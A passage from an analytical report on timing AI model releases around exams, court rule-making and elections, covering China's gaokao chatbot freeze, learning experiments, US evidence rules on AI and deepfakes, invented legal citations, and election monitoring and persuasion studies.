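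The course had 86 students instead of the usual 30 or fewer, and the final was a different exam, so AI may not account for the whole drop. No new release was involved either, since students had been able to use capable models for years. But Serrano changed the format between the midterm and the final, which shows that one teacher can adapt within a single term.

### When the damage to learning happens

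Randomised experiments give better evidence on whether AI itself affects learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that had safeguards against simply taking the answers, and some without AI. Ordinary access improved performance during practice by 48%, but when the researchers removed it for the exam, those students scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards removed most of this harm.

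Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more encouraging result with undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. Students read about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI, then took a test without help. Those who had used AI scored higher, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students with AI also spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up.

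The two experiments differ in subject, age group and length, so they don't contradict each other. In both, AI's effect on learning depended on whether it did the students' work for them. Developers can influence this through product design, as the safeguards in Turkey did, and that might protect learning more than a later release date would.

These results also make it harder to treat an exam as a critical date. For a supervised exam, the harm builds up during practice in the weeks or months beforehand. A model released at the start of term can affect all of that practice, while one released two days before the exam can affect almost none of it. For take-home exams, even a release in the last few days matters. A developer trying to protect both kinds of exam would have to wait until term was over.

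### Switching off photo questions during the gaokao

China has the clearest case of companies freezing AI tools during an exam. The gaokao, the national university entrance exam, takes place over several days each June and is often the only thing admissions officials consider. About 13.4 million students took it in 2025 (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*).

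During exam hours from 7 to 10 June that year, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition, so users couldn't photograph a question and ask for the answer. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted some photos but wouldn't answer questions about a test paper. TMTPost reported that chatbots also restricted replies to some messages containing words such as "gaokao" or the names of exam subjects, and that DeepSeek was the strictest.

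It isn't clear who decided on the freeze. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, described the restrictions as voluntary but noted that many people saw them as coordinated. On 26 May 2026, twelve days before the next gaokao, Doubao's customer service told reporters that it would disable photo questions but hadn't yet received notice. Baidu said it had received no notice of restrictions on its Wenxin chatbot, according to *"高考期间AI工具将禁用"?* (2026), a roundup on the Chinese news portal Sina. The companies seem to have been waiting for instructions, but the roundup doesn't identify who would send them.

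The restrictions returned in 2026. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026) describes how, on the morning of 7 June, two reporters from the *Southern Metropolis Daily* stood outside an exam centre in Shenzhen and sent Doubao an image of a mock paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed for fairness and would reopen after each paper. On a Huawei phone, it rejected the image as unsuitable. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same image.

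Most other features kept working. 王 (2026) noted in *大厂AI，激战高考* that users could still identify food and scenery from photos and use text chat as normal. The freeze therefore made cheating slower but still possible. Someone outside the exam room who received a photo of a question could type it in, although that would be awkward for a geometry diagram. People could also have run an open-weight model on their own computers.

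Candidates may not bring a phone, smartwatch or smart glasses into the exam room, even switched off, and the centre in Shenzhen used AI to watch for cheating. A candidate would have to get a device past these checks before a working chatbot could help. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor quoted in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), argued that the freeze was still worthwhile because AI could magnify even a tiny loophole. The Singapore commentary expressed more doubt that the freeze closed any real loopholes.

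No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the freeze reduced cheating. The companies could provide a useful clue by comparing how many images of exam questions they refused during exam hours with how many they refused during the same hours a week earlier. The comparison would need care because some of the refused images came from journalists.

The disruption to other users also lacks a proper estimate. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that the 2025 freeze affected some university students who weren't taking the gaokao. They lost a function for a few hours on each of a few days. This seems a small disruption compared with delaying a whole model for every user, and the companies could limit it to those hours because they knew in advance when almost all of the possible harm would occur.

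Chinese AI companies also plan around the gaokao for commercial reasons. In 2026 Tencent launched an AI adviser for candidates, and Alibaba's Quark upgraded its free service for choosing universities. These tools are in demand once the results come out. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) cites media reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on 25 June 2025 alone. AI companies can evidently schedule features around a school calendar when they have a reason to.

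### How long universities take to change their assessments

Universities have taken years to adapt to ChatGPT. At the Texas university, 63% of the courses Chirikov studied had an AI policy by autumn 2025, three years after the release. The figure probably overstates how far the courses had adapted, because an instructor can add a paragraph about AI to a syllabus without changing the assignments.

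Zumel Dumlao and colleagues used a language model to work out, from tens of thousands of syllabuses, how much each kind of work counted towards the grade. Instructors' reliance on work that AI could do peaked during the pandemic, and they had started moving back towards supervised assessment before ChatGPT came out. By the end of the study in autumn 2025, the typical course still depended more on unsupervised work than before the pandemic. ChatGPT may have encouraged the return to supervised exams, but some of it would have happened anyway.

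The Israeli university had changed even less. Hausman and colleagues surveyed students and staff in spring 2025 and found that every student was using AI for coursework by the autumn 2024 term, while teaching staff had "barely adjusted". Some universities have also sped up student use. FutureEd notes that they often give students free access to premium chatbots, even as many professors warn against using AI for assignments.

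A six-week delay does little to help a university that needs three years to change its assessments, unless the delay moves the release past a fixed date, such as the end of exams. In Texas, delaying ChatGPT by thirteen days would have kept it out of the autumn 2022 exams altogether.

That delay would also have given instructors two weeks less to think about ChatGPT before writing their spring syllabuses, and many of them would have been away for the holidays. Spring courses might have been slightly worse prepared, and the autumn grades that the delay was supposed to protect hardly changed even without it. To protect the spring term as well, OpenAI would have had to wait about six months, until the summer. Instructors would then have had a few months to revise their courses before the autumn. That is enough time for one professor to replace a take-home essay with a supervised exam, but not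 for a university to redesign its degrees or find rooms and staff for thousands of extra exams.

Some changes to assessment also last longer than others. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems like the ALEKS graphs, which students can't paste into a chatbot, but they warn that AI agents that can control a web browser may soon do those too. A school could spend a year rewriting its homework this way, only for the next release to undo the work in the middle of term. Supervised exams without devices are much less affected by new models' abilities, so a university that uses them for its important assessments has less reason to care when the next model comes out.

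## Court records and the pace of legal rule-making

Each court case has its own filing deadlines and trial date, and these fall throughout the year, so a developer can't avoid them by delaying a release, as it could with polling day or the gaokao. Courts can also correct mistakes. A judge can disregard a citation to a case that doesn't exist, and if the judge misses it, the losing side can appeal. The date of a judgment may still be critical for the people in that case, since an appeal can come too late for someone who has already lost a home. Across a whole court system, though, misuse does about as much harm in one week as in another, so *w*(*t*) in the formula for total harm is close to flat.

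Release timing could therefore help courts mainly by giving them more time to adapt, and the time they need varies widely. A single judge may need only a day to change what lawyers must do in that courtroom, but changing the rules of evidence for every US federal court takes years.

### The federal timetable and Rule 707

Under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, the US Supreme Court makes the rules, but committees do most of the drafting and review. U.S. Courts' *How the Rulemaking Process Works* describes the steps. An advisory committee considers a suggestion and, if it wants to go ahead, asks the Standing Committee for permission to publish a draft. After public comment, the advisory committee can drop the draft, revise it or send it on. The Standing Committee then reviews it, followed by the Judicial Conference (the judiciary's main policy-making body) and the Supreme Court. The Court has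 to adopt a rule before 1 May for it to take effect on 1 December that year, and Congress can reject, change or postpone it in the months between. The process usually takes two to three years, according to U.S. Courts.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying AI since 2023. One of its concerns is a gap in Rule 702, which requires an expert witness to use reliable methods and enough data. Someone could avoid those requirements by offering an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a witness might run facial recognition software without understanding it and then present the match as evidence (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such evidence.

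The table sets the usual timetable, mostly as DRI gives it, beside what happened to Rule 707, using dates from the law firm Proskauer.

| Stage | Usual timing | Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee votes to publish a draft | No fixed time | 2 May 2025, by 8 votes to 1 |
| Standing Committee allows publication | Usually June | 10 June 2025 |
| Public comment | About six months | 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 |
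| Advisory committee reconsiders the draft | One or two months after comments close | 7 May 2026: revised and held back |
| Standing Committee gives final approval | June | Not reached |
| Judicial Conference approves | September | Not reached |
| Supreme Court adopts the rule | By 1 May the next year | Not reached |
| Rule takes effect unless Congress objects | 1 December | Not reached |

If every reviewing body had approved the first draft, Rule 707 would have taken effect on 1 December 2027, more than 27 months after publication. About 18 of those months would have come after the Standing Committee's final approval, when drafting is normally over. Rules unrelated to AI take this long too. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was finishing work on an amendment about witnesses' earlier statements, which was then expected to take effect in December 2026.

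Rule 707 fell behind because people disagreed about it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw no problem yet. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 was enough. Trial lawyers worried that the phrase "machine-generated" would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the experts.

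The committee's new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead, normally requires an expert to explain the system, and makes the party using the evidence warn the other side. The draft needs a fresh round of public comment, but the committee decided to consult technology specialists before publishing it. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest possible start more than three years away. If the committee votes to publish in spring 2027, the rule can take effect in December 2029. But it may never take effect. By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

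Between the publication of the first draft and early December 2026, Anthropic put at least six frontier models on general release (Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, then Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2). OpenAI released at least four (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). Together, the two companies released about one model every seven weeks. At that pace, the total would exceed 30 by December 2029. In the earlier notation, τ(AI) is far shorter than τ(response).

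But most of those releases probably don't change what the rule should say. A requirement to show that a system works reliably applies to next year's model as well as this year's, much as a supervised exam does. The more serious problem with a slow process is that courts have no agreed test in the meantime. A six-week delay to one model would last about 5% as long as even the shortest timetable for Rule 707. The advisory committee also meets only in spring and autumn, so it may have no chance to vote during the six extra weeks.

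### A deepfake rule kept in reserve

The same committee has drafted a rule for evidence secretly fabricated with AI. Rule 901 currently sets a low bar for showing that a recording is genuine. A party needs only enough evidence for a jury to accept it, and a witness who recognises the voice is usually sufficient.

Draft Rule 901(c) would set a stricter, two-step test for evidence challenged as a deepfake. A party who says an item is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice would normally no longer be enough, since a good fake could fool that witness too.

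The committee doesn't think courts need this rule yet. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey of federal judges that influenced the decision. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said that someone had challenged a photo, video or recording in their court as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen it happen once. But judges can report only the fakes that somebody questions. Brinsa also describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the committee heard about the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

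The committee wants to finish drafting Rule 901(c) in advance so that it would be "ready to go without delay" if fakes become common. That would save drafting time, but public comment and the later approvals would still take more than two years on the usual timetable. The wording may also become outdated in the meantime. Its definition of generative AI comes from an October 2023 executive order, and the committee is already asking whether the rule should cover other kinds of AI.

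Waiting has some advantages. One witness told the committee in January that the extra time to get Rule 707 right was "well worth it", partly because judges would gain experience that could improve the rule (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules). This applies the argument for learning before acting to the regulator instead of the developer. The argument holds only if courts notice enough of the bad evidence to learn from it.

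### Invented citations since 2023

Courts have much better records of a simpler problem, which is that language models sometimes invent legal cases. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, nearly seven months after ChatGPT's release, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

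Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Mata* wasn't quite the earliest, as the database includes decisions from Brazil and Australia in April and May 2023.

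The database had 212 cases on 16 July 2025, according to Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Some of that elevenfold rise must come from Charlotin and others finding older decisions. Robert also gives the figures for each quarter of 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Average per day |
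|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. But the decline may partly reflect how long cases take to reach the database. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, and decisions were spread evenly through the spring, about 1,630 of the cases in the November database date from 17 May or earlier. On 17 May, the database had only 1,455, so about 175 decisions were missing, most of them probably recent. If another 175 are missing now, the true average since July is about 4.6 a day, barely below the spring figure.

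Most people who file invented citations have no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers, roughly a third of the total. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School and found that self-represented people also account for most of the US cases. Many can't afford a lawyer, so they use free or cheap AI tools.

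In June 2026, the US accounted for 1,116 of the 1,600 cases worldwide, or about 70%, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). US court records are unusually easy to search, so this share doesn't mean American lawyers are worse at checking their work. A separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

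The database also depends on somebody noticing a fake citation and a judge writing about it, so it misses fakes in cases that settle before anyone checks the brief. The count can rise while the number of fakes falls if judges start checking every citation, or do the reverse if they tire of the problem and ignore fakes. Oliver Roberts has proposed that US courts report every AI-related penalty to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would fill some gaps in the record but still miss fakes that nobody catches.

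### New models or more users

The number of these cases rose slowly. If new releases had caused most of them, it should have jumped after ChatGPT came out and again after later models. Cases appeared only two or three times a month in spring 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, but about five times a day a year later (Fortune, 2026). In the US, the number grew from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter of that year, according to TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*. People could get invented cases from a chatbot throughout this period, so the spread of ordinary use seems a better explanation than any one release.

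Surveys fit that explanation, but they don't cover the people it concerns. Hicks cites one in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. There seems to be no comparable figure for people who represent themselves.

Scientific papers provide better evidence, because researchers can check references without waiting for a judge to flag them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and the paper conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. The problem was worse in fields that adopted AI quickly. These findings make it less likely that court cases rose only because judges were looking harder.

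Researchers could do the same audit for courts by taking a random sample of briefs from each week since 2022 and checking whether the share with fake citations jumps after a release. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records, offers software that checks the citations in a brief against more than 18 million known ones. The quarterly database figures are too coarse to show such a jump, because releases come only weeks apart and a judge may rule months after a lawyer files a brief.

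If Charlotin is right that newer models invent fewer cases, delaying one could do harm. Suppose courts would otherwise record five incidents a day and a new model would prevent a tenth of them. Holding it back for six weeks would lead to about 21 more incidents. The real effect could be smaller, since people using free tools may not get the newest model straight away.

Better models can also make errors harder to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had since overturned. A citation checker won't catch a bad concession, and it will pass an overturned case because the case exists. A litigant could therefore end up with a worse brief even if the model invents fewer citations.

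### Orders, fines and warnings

Judges can act before the federal rules change. In May 2023, before Castel had ruled in *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued a standing order (an instruction for every case in his court) requiring lawyers to certify that a person would check any text drafted by AI. Other judges have decided they don't need such orders. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a senior judge in the federal court for eastern Virginia confirmed in June 2026 that the Alexandria courthouse wouldn't issue any. The firm advised lawyers there to expect penalties for fake citations anyway.

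States can change formal rules faster too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule requiring verification that authorities cited in filings exist. The rule's docket number dates from 2026 and the library described the rule in June, so the formal stage seems to have taken less than six months. State rules may matter more than federal ones, because state courts receive the vast majority of US cases.

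Penalties vary a lot. A New York appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $5,000 for papers containing 23 fake citations, many filed after the lawyer knew of the problem (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*). A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered them to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). But the majority of a federal appeals court panel in Chicago only urged a lawyer to take more care after receiving a brief with what one judge called "an astonishing number" of false citations (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*).

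In England, the High Court issued a stronger warning in its June 2025 *Ayinde* ruling, which covered two cases where lawyers had cited authorities that didn't exist. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. They also said guidance alone was not enough and told the profession's leaders to take practical steps. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report, published seventeen months after the ruling, that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search.

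Courts have made the same mistake, although they are supposed to catch other people's errors. In July 2025 two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew faulty rulings, and both later told a senator that their staff had used AI.

It's hard to tell whether any of these measures reduced violations. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Willison recalled expecting the publicity around *Mata* to deter other lawyers, but the cases kept coming. Fines may still have had some effect, because many more people were using AI by then and there might have been even more fake citations without them. Fines probably work better on lawyers, who risk their careers and read about other lawyers' penalties, than on someone fighting one eviction without legal help.

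A fair test would compare courts that issued standing orders with similar courts that didn't, before and after the orders. Researchers would need to audit the briefs rather than just count published decisions, because a judge who issues an order may also look harder for violations. They could also check whether the share of briefs with fake citations fell faster among lawyers than among people representing themselves, as one would expect if professional penalties were working.

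### What earlier notice could change

Because federal rules normally take effect only on 1 December, a few months' notice can sometimes bring a rule into force a year sooner. Suppose a developer plans to release a video model in October 2027 and tells the evidence committee about it in April. If the model's abilities persuade the committee to act at its spring meeting, a draft rule could go out for comment that August and take effect in December 2029. If the committee first sees the model in October, it might not publish a draft until August 2028, and the rule would take effect in December 2030. Six months' notice would therefore give courts the rule a year earlier, though they would still go more than two years without it after the release. Delaying the release by six weeks without telling the committee would shorten that gap by six weeks at most.

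Notice alone might not persuade the committee, which has held back partly because it has seen so few deepfake disputes. Testing access could provide evidence before the disputes arrive. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, which ran the survey of judges, could show mock jurors and forensic experts a mix of real and generated recordings and measure how often each group was fooled. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) finds that the present rules assume people can distinguish real from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, and the results would bear directly on that assumption.

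Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee at its Boston meeting on 15 October 2026 that AI images keep improving, and she doubted that a scientific way to detect them would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell media from recent models apart from authentic material. Brinsa points out that both work on labelling AI-generated content, so they may favour labels over detection. Independent tests would let the committee check the developers' claims. The draft note to Rule 707 similarly calls for courts to consider, when dealing with AI evidence, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

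Even good test results wouldn't settle who should pay for expert witnesses or how broadly a rule should define AI, and they wouldn't shorten the 18 months after final approval. Individual judges and state courts could act on the results much sooner. A month's notice of a convincing voice-copying tool would give them enough time to warn staff and ask lawyers to keep original recordings. Such notice would do little about invented citations, which judges have known about since 2023. The software for checking citations is already free, but courts need someone to run it.

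## Election monitoring and persuasion experiments

Elections are the strongest case for moving a release away from a date. Lies about polling times stop mattering once the polls close, and officials usually know the day years ahead. But some elections come with much less warning. Britain and France both called snap elections for July 2024, as the engineering body IET noted in its report on AI in those campaigns. On 29 May, five weeks before the British vote, the Alan Turing Institute was still urging two regulators, Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, to use the little time left, Horton (2024) reported. A developer planning a June launch would have had about six weeks' notice of the British election.

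### What developers held back in 2024

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and said it would not release the tool widely yet. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". Two months earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden had told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. That call was made without Voice Engine, so other voice-imitation tools remained available while OpenAI withheld its own.

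OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access to Voice Engine. It later said the preview was meant to raise awareness of synthetic voices and encourage organisations to stop using voices to confirm people's identity. This gave organisations some head start, but it was more useful to banks than to election offices.

OpenAI took longer to release its video generator Sora, which it showed in mid-February 2024 and released in December, a month after the US presidential election. In March its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said OpenAI would release nothing it wasn't confident about "when it comes to how it might affect global elections", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI will release Sora to the public this year*. CyberScoop later wrote that worries about disinformation had led the company to wait until after the vote.

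OpenAI had other reasons to delay Sora. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) described a race to cut Sora's prohibitive cost, and The Decoder mentioned technical problems and talks with policymakers and the entertainment industry. If cost was the main obstacle, Sora might have come out in December even without an election. Murati's condition also concerned confidence in the safeguards, so it would have allowed a September launch if OpenAI had been satisfied with them by then.

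Sora 2 came out in September 2025, about five weeks before Virginia and New Jersey elected governors. Fortune (2025) reported that the advocacy group Public Citizen accused OpenAI of rushing it out to beat competitors. OpenAI closed the Sora app in March 2026, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), so it was unavailable for most of the midterm campaign.

Developers also tried something close to a feature freeze. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering election questions late in the 2024 US campaign, while Perplexity kept answering and said its product was highly accurate. A company can impose such a restriction much faster than it can reschedule a launch. But the restriction also blocks correct answers, and voters can still ask another company's chatbot.

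In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI election content at the Munich Security Conference, the day after OpenAI first showed Sora. They agreed to work on labelling and detecting such content, assess their models' risks and deal with deceptive material on their platforms, but made no commitments about release dates. In slides from that May, OpenAI (2024) described its own approach in similar terms, with an emphasis on enforcing its policies and directing people to accurate voting information.

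### Release dates around the 2026 midterms

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both came out within two weeks of the US midterms on 3 November 2026, but neither date shows that the developer timed the release to avoid the election.

Anthropic's previous two Fable releases were about twelve weeks apart. Another twelve weeks would have put Fable 5.2 on 24 November, so by that measure it came early. OpenAI's stated reason for not launching GPT-6.1 Astra in October was unrelated to voting. Both companies had released frontier models in September, when the campaign was well under way. If a developer deliberately avoids releasing a model around an election, it needs to announce the policy beforehand, because outsiders can't distinguish an unannounced policy from a coincidence.

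### What monitors found in 2024

The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) used public reports to look for widely spread AI-made content in the British, French and European Parliament elections during June and July 2024. IET reported that the researchers confirmed 16 viral cases in the British campaign. The centre's final report found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the US presidential race, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

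In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell reports that CETaS found no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation meaningfully affected any election result that year. There was little AI disinformation compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

Some of the harm Stockwell describes has little to do with polling day. People made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, which might discourage women from standing in later elections. Others wrongly claimed that a real candidate was AI-generated because of an edited profile picture, and the candidate received abuse. Delaying a release until after an election would postpone these harms but not prevent them.

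The Knight Institute's review examined 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections around the world, drawn from a database kept by *WIRED* magazine. Its researchers found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, many of which came from campaigns improving their own material. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

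That estimate matters more for release timing than the count does. If someone could have hired an impersonator to record the New Hampshire robocall, withholding a voice model would have made the call slightly more expensive. The Knight First Amendment Institute also cites a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes" made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US election. But the estimate is for individual cases. A few hundred dollars is affordable for one video but not for each of 10,000 different videos, and AI's main advantage may be in producing videos in such large numbers.

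### Few known cases and little known effect

These reviews found few cases and no clear effect on results, and the two findings have different weaknesses. The count depends on what people notice and report. The Knight researchers acknowledged that the *WIRED* database could be missing many entries. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had 133 entries. Fakes that circulate in private messages may never reach either list. Even so, both totals are small for a year in which dozens of countries voted.

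A low count also doesn't show that each case had little effect. One convincing fake in a close mayoral race could matter more than a hundred jokes about a president. Stockwell thinks local contests are more vulnerable because voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers are watching. CREST's *Disinformation*, a summary of research on the 2024 elections, reports little direct evidence of effects but notes that almost no one has studied influence operations in conflict settings.

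The finding that audiences already agreed with the fakes is better evidence of a small effect on whom people vote for, but it doesn't rule out an effect on whether they vote. Researchers could have tested for an effect on turnout directly after the New Hampshire robocall, because US states keep records of who voted. With the list of numbers called, they could have compared turnout in those households with turnout in similar households that got no call.

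For 2024, election monitoring and persuasion experiments at least point the same way. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) concluded that AI disinformation campaigns had been rarer and less effective than most people expected, and noted that the best-known fakes in the US and Taiwan were quickly exposed.

### More AI content in 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, found people using AI for financial scams, for attempts to reduce turnout and for disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some had also planted false material for chatbots to pick up. Of the scams and the attempts to reduce turnout, only the latter give a developer much reason to avoid releasing AI in the weeks before a vote, because they must happen before voting ends, while scammers can use a politician's face at any time.

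Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies they spent less than about $63,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have worked very well. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans suffered heavy losses at every level. These results are weak evidence about the ads' effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and a bad year for Republicans everywhere could hide a small benefit from the ads. Researchers could get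 closer to an answer by comparing areas where an ad ran often with similar areas where it ran rarely.

Monitors also looked for false claims and unrest. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms appearing 432 times across 12 platforms by 26 October. NewsGuard didn't say that all of them involved AI. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reported that the election results had raised tensions in political communities online but had not spurred disruptive activity.

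In October OpenAI also reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who said that legitimate outlets had published some of the work. OpenAI stopped the operatives by monitoring its own service. Delaying its next model until after the vote wouldn't have stopped them, because they used one that was already public.

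### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can also mislead voters when nobody intends it to. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 21% of US adults said before the midterms that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% said they had used a chatbot for election information. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI.

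Estimates of how often chatbots are wrong also vary. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of the answers they gave about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. Claude was wrong about a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

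Bode and Groome report that a separate audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University found most chatbot answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

If everyone in Pew's 8% asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5% to 14% would give 0.4% to 1.1% of adults a wrong answer. Far fewer would lose their vote, because many people check elsewhere or ask about something that wouldn't stop them from voting. The number of lost votes could still exceed the margin in a very close race, although the errors would help one side only if the other side's supporters received more of them.

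These errors are tied to a critical date, but they came from models people were already using. Holding back a newer model would not have fixed them, and might have done harm if the newer model was more accurate. A last-minute release carries a different risk, because nobody has time to check the new model's answers state by state. Developers could reduce both risks by directing users with voting questions to official websites in the last few weeks before an election.

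Testing a model's safeguards takes time too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran its main study of popular chatbots from February to August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. EconoTimes reported that only one company had made a major improvement by October, when follow-up tests of image tools were run. A model released that month would have come out too late for the main study. The follow-up took much less time, so a monitoring group with its questions ready may need only a few weeks to test a new model.

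### Whether persuasion matters more near the vote

If AI can change people's political views but the change fades, a conversation just before polling day should affect the result more than one months earlier. The best data on fading come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments with 6,923 people.

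In the first experiment, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than human debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a later experiment, it moved opinion 5.9 points more than canvassers did. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

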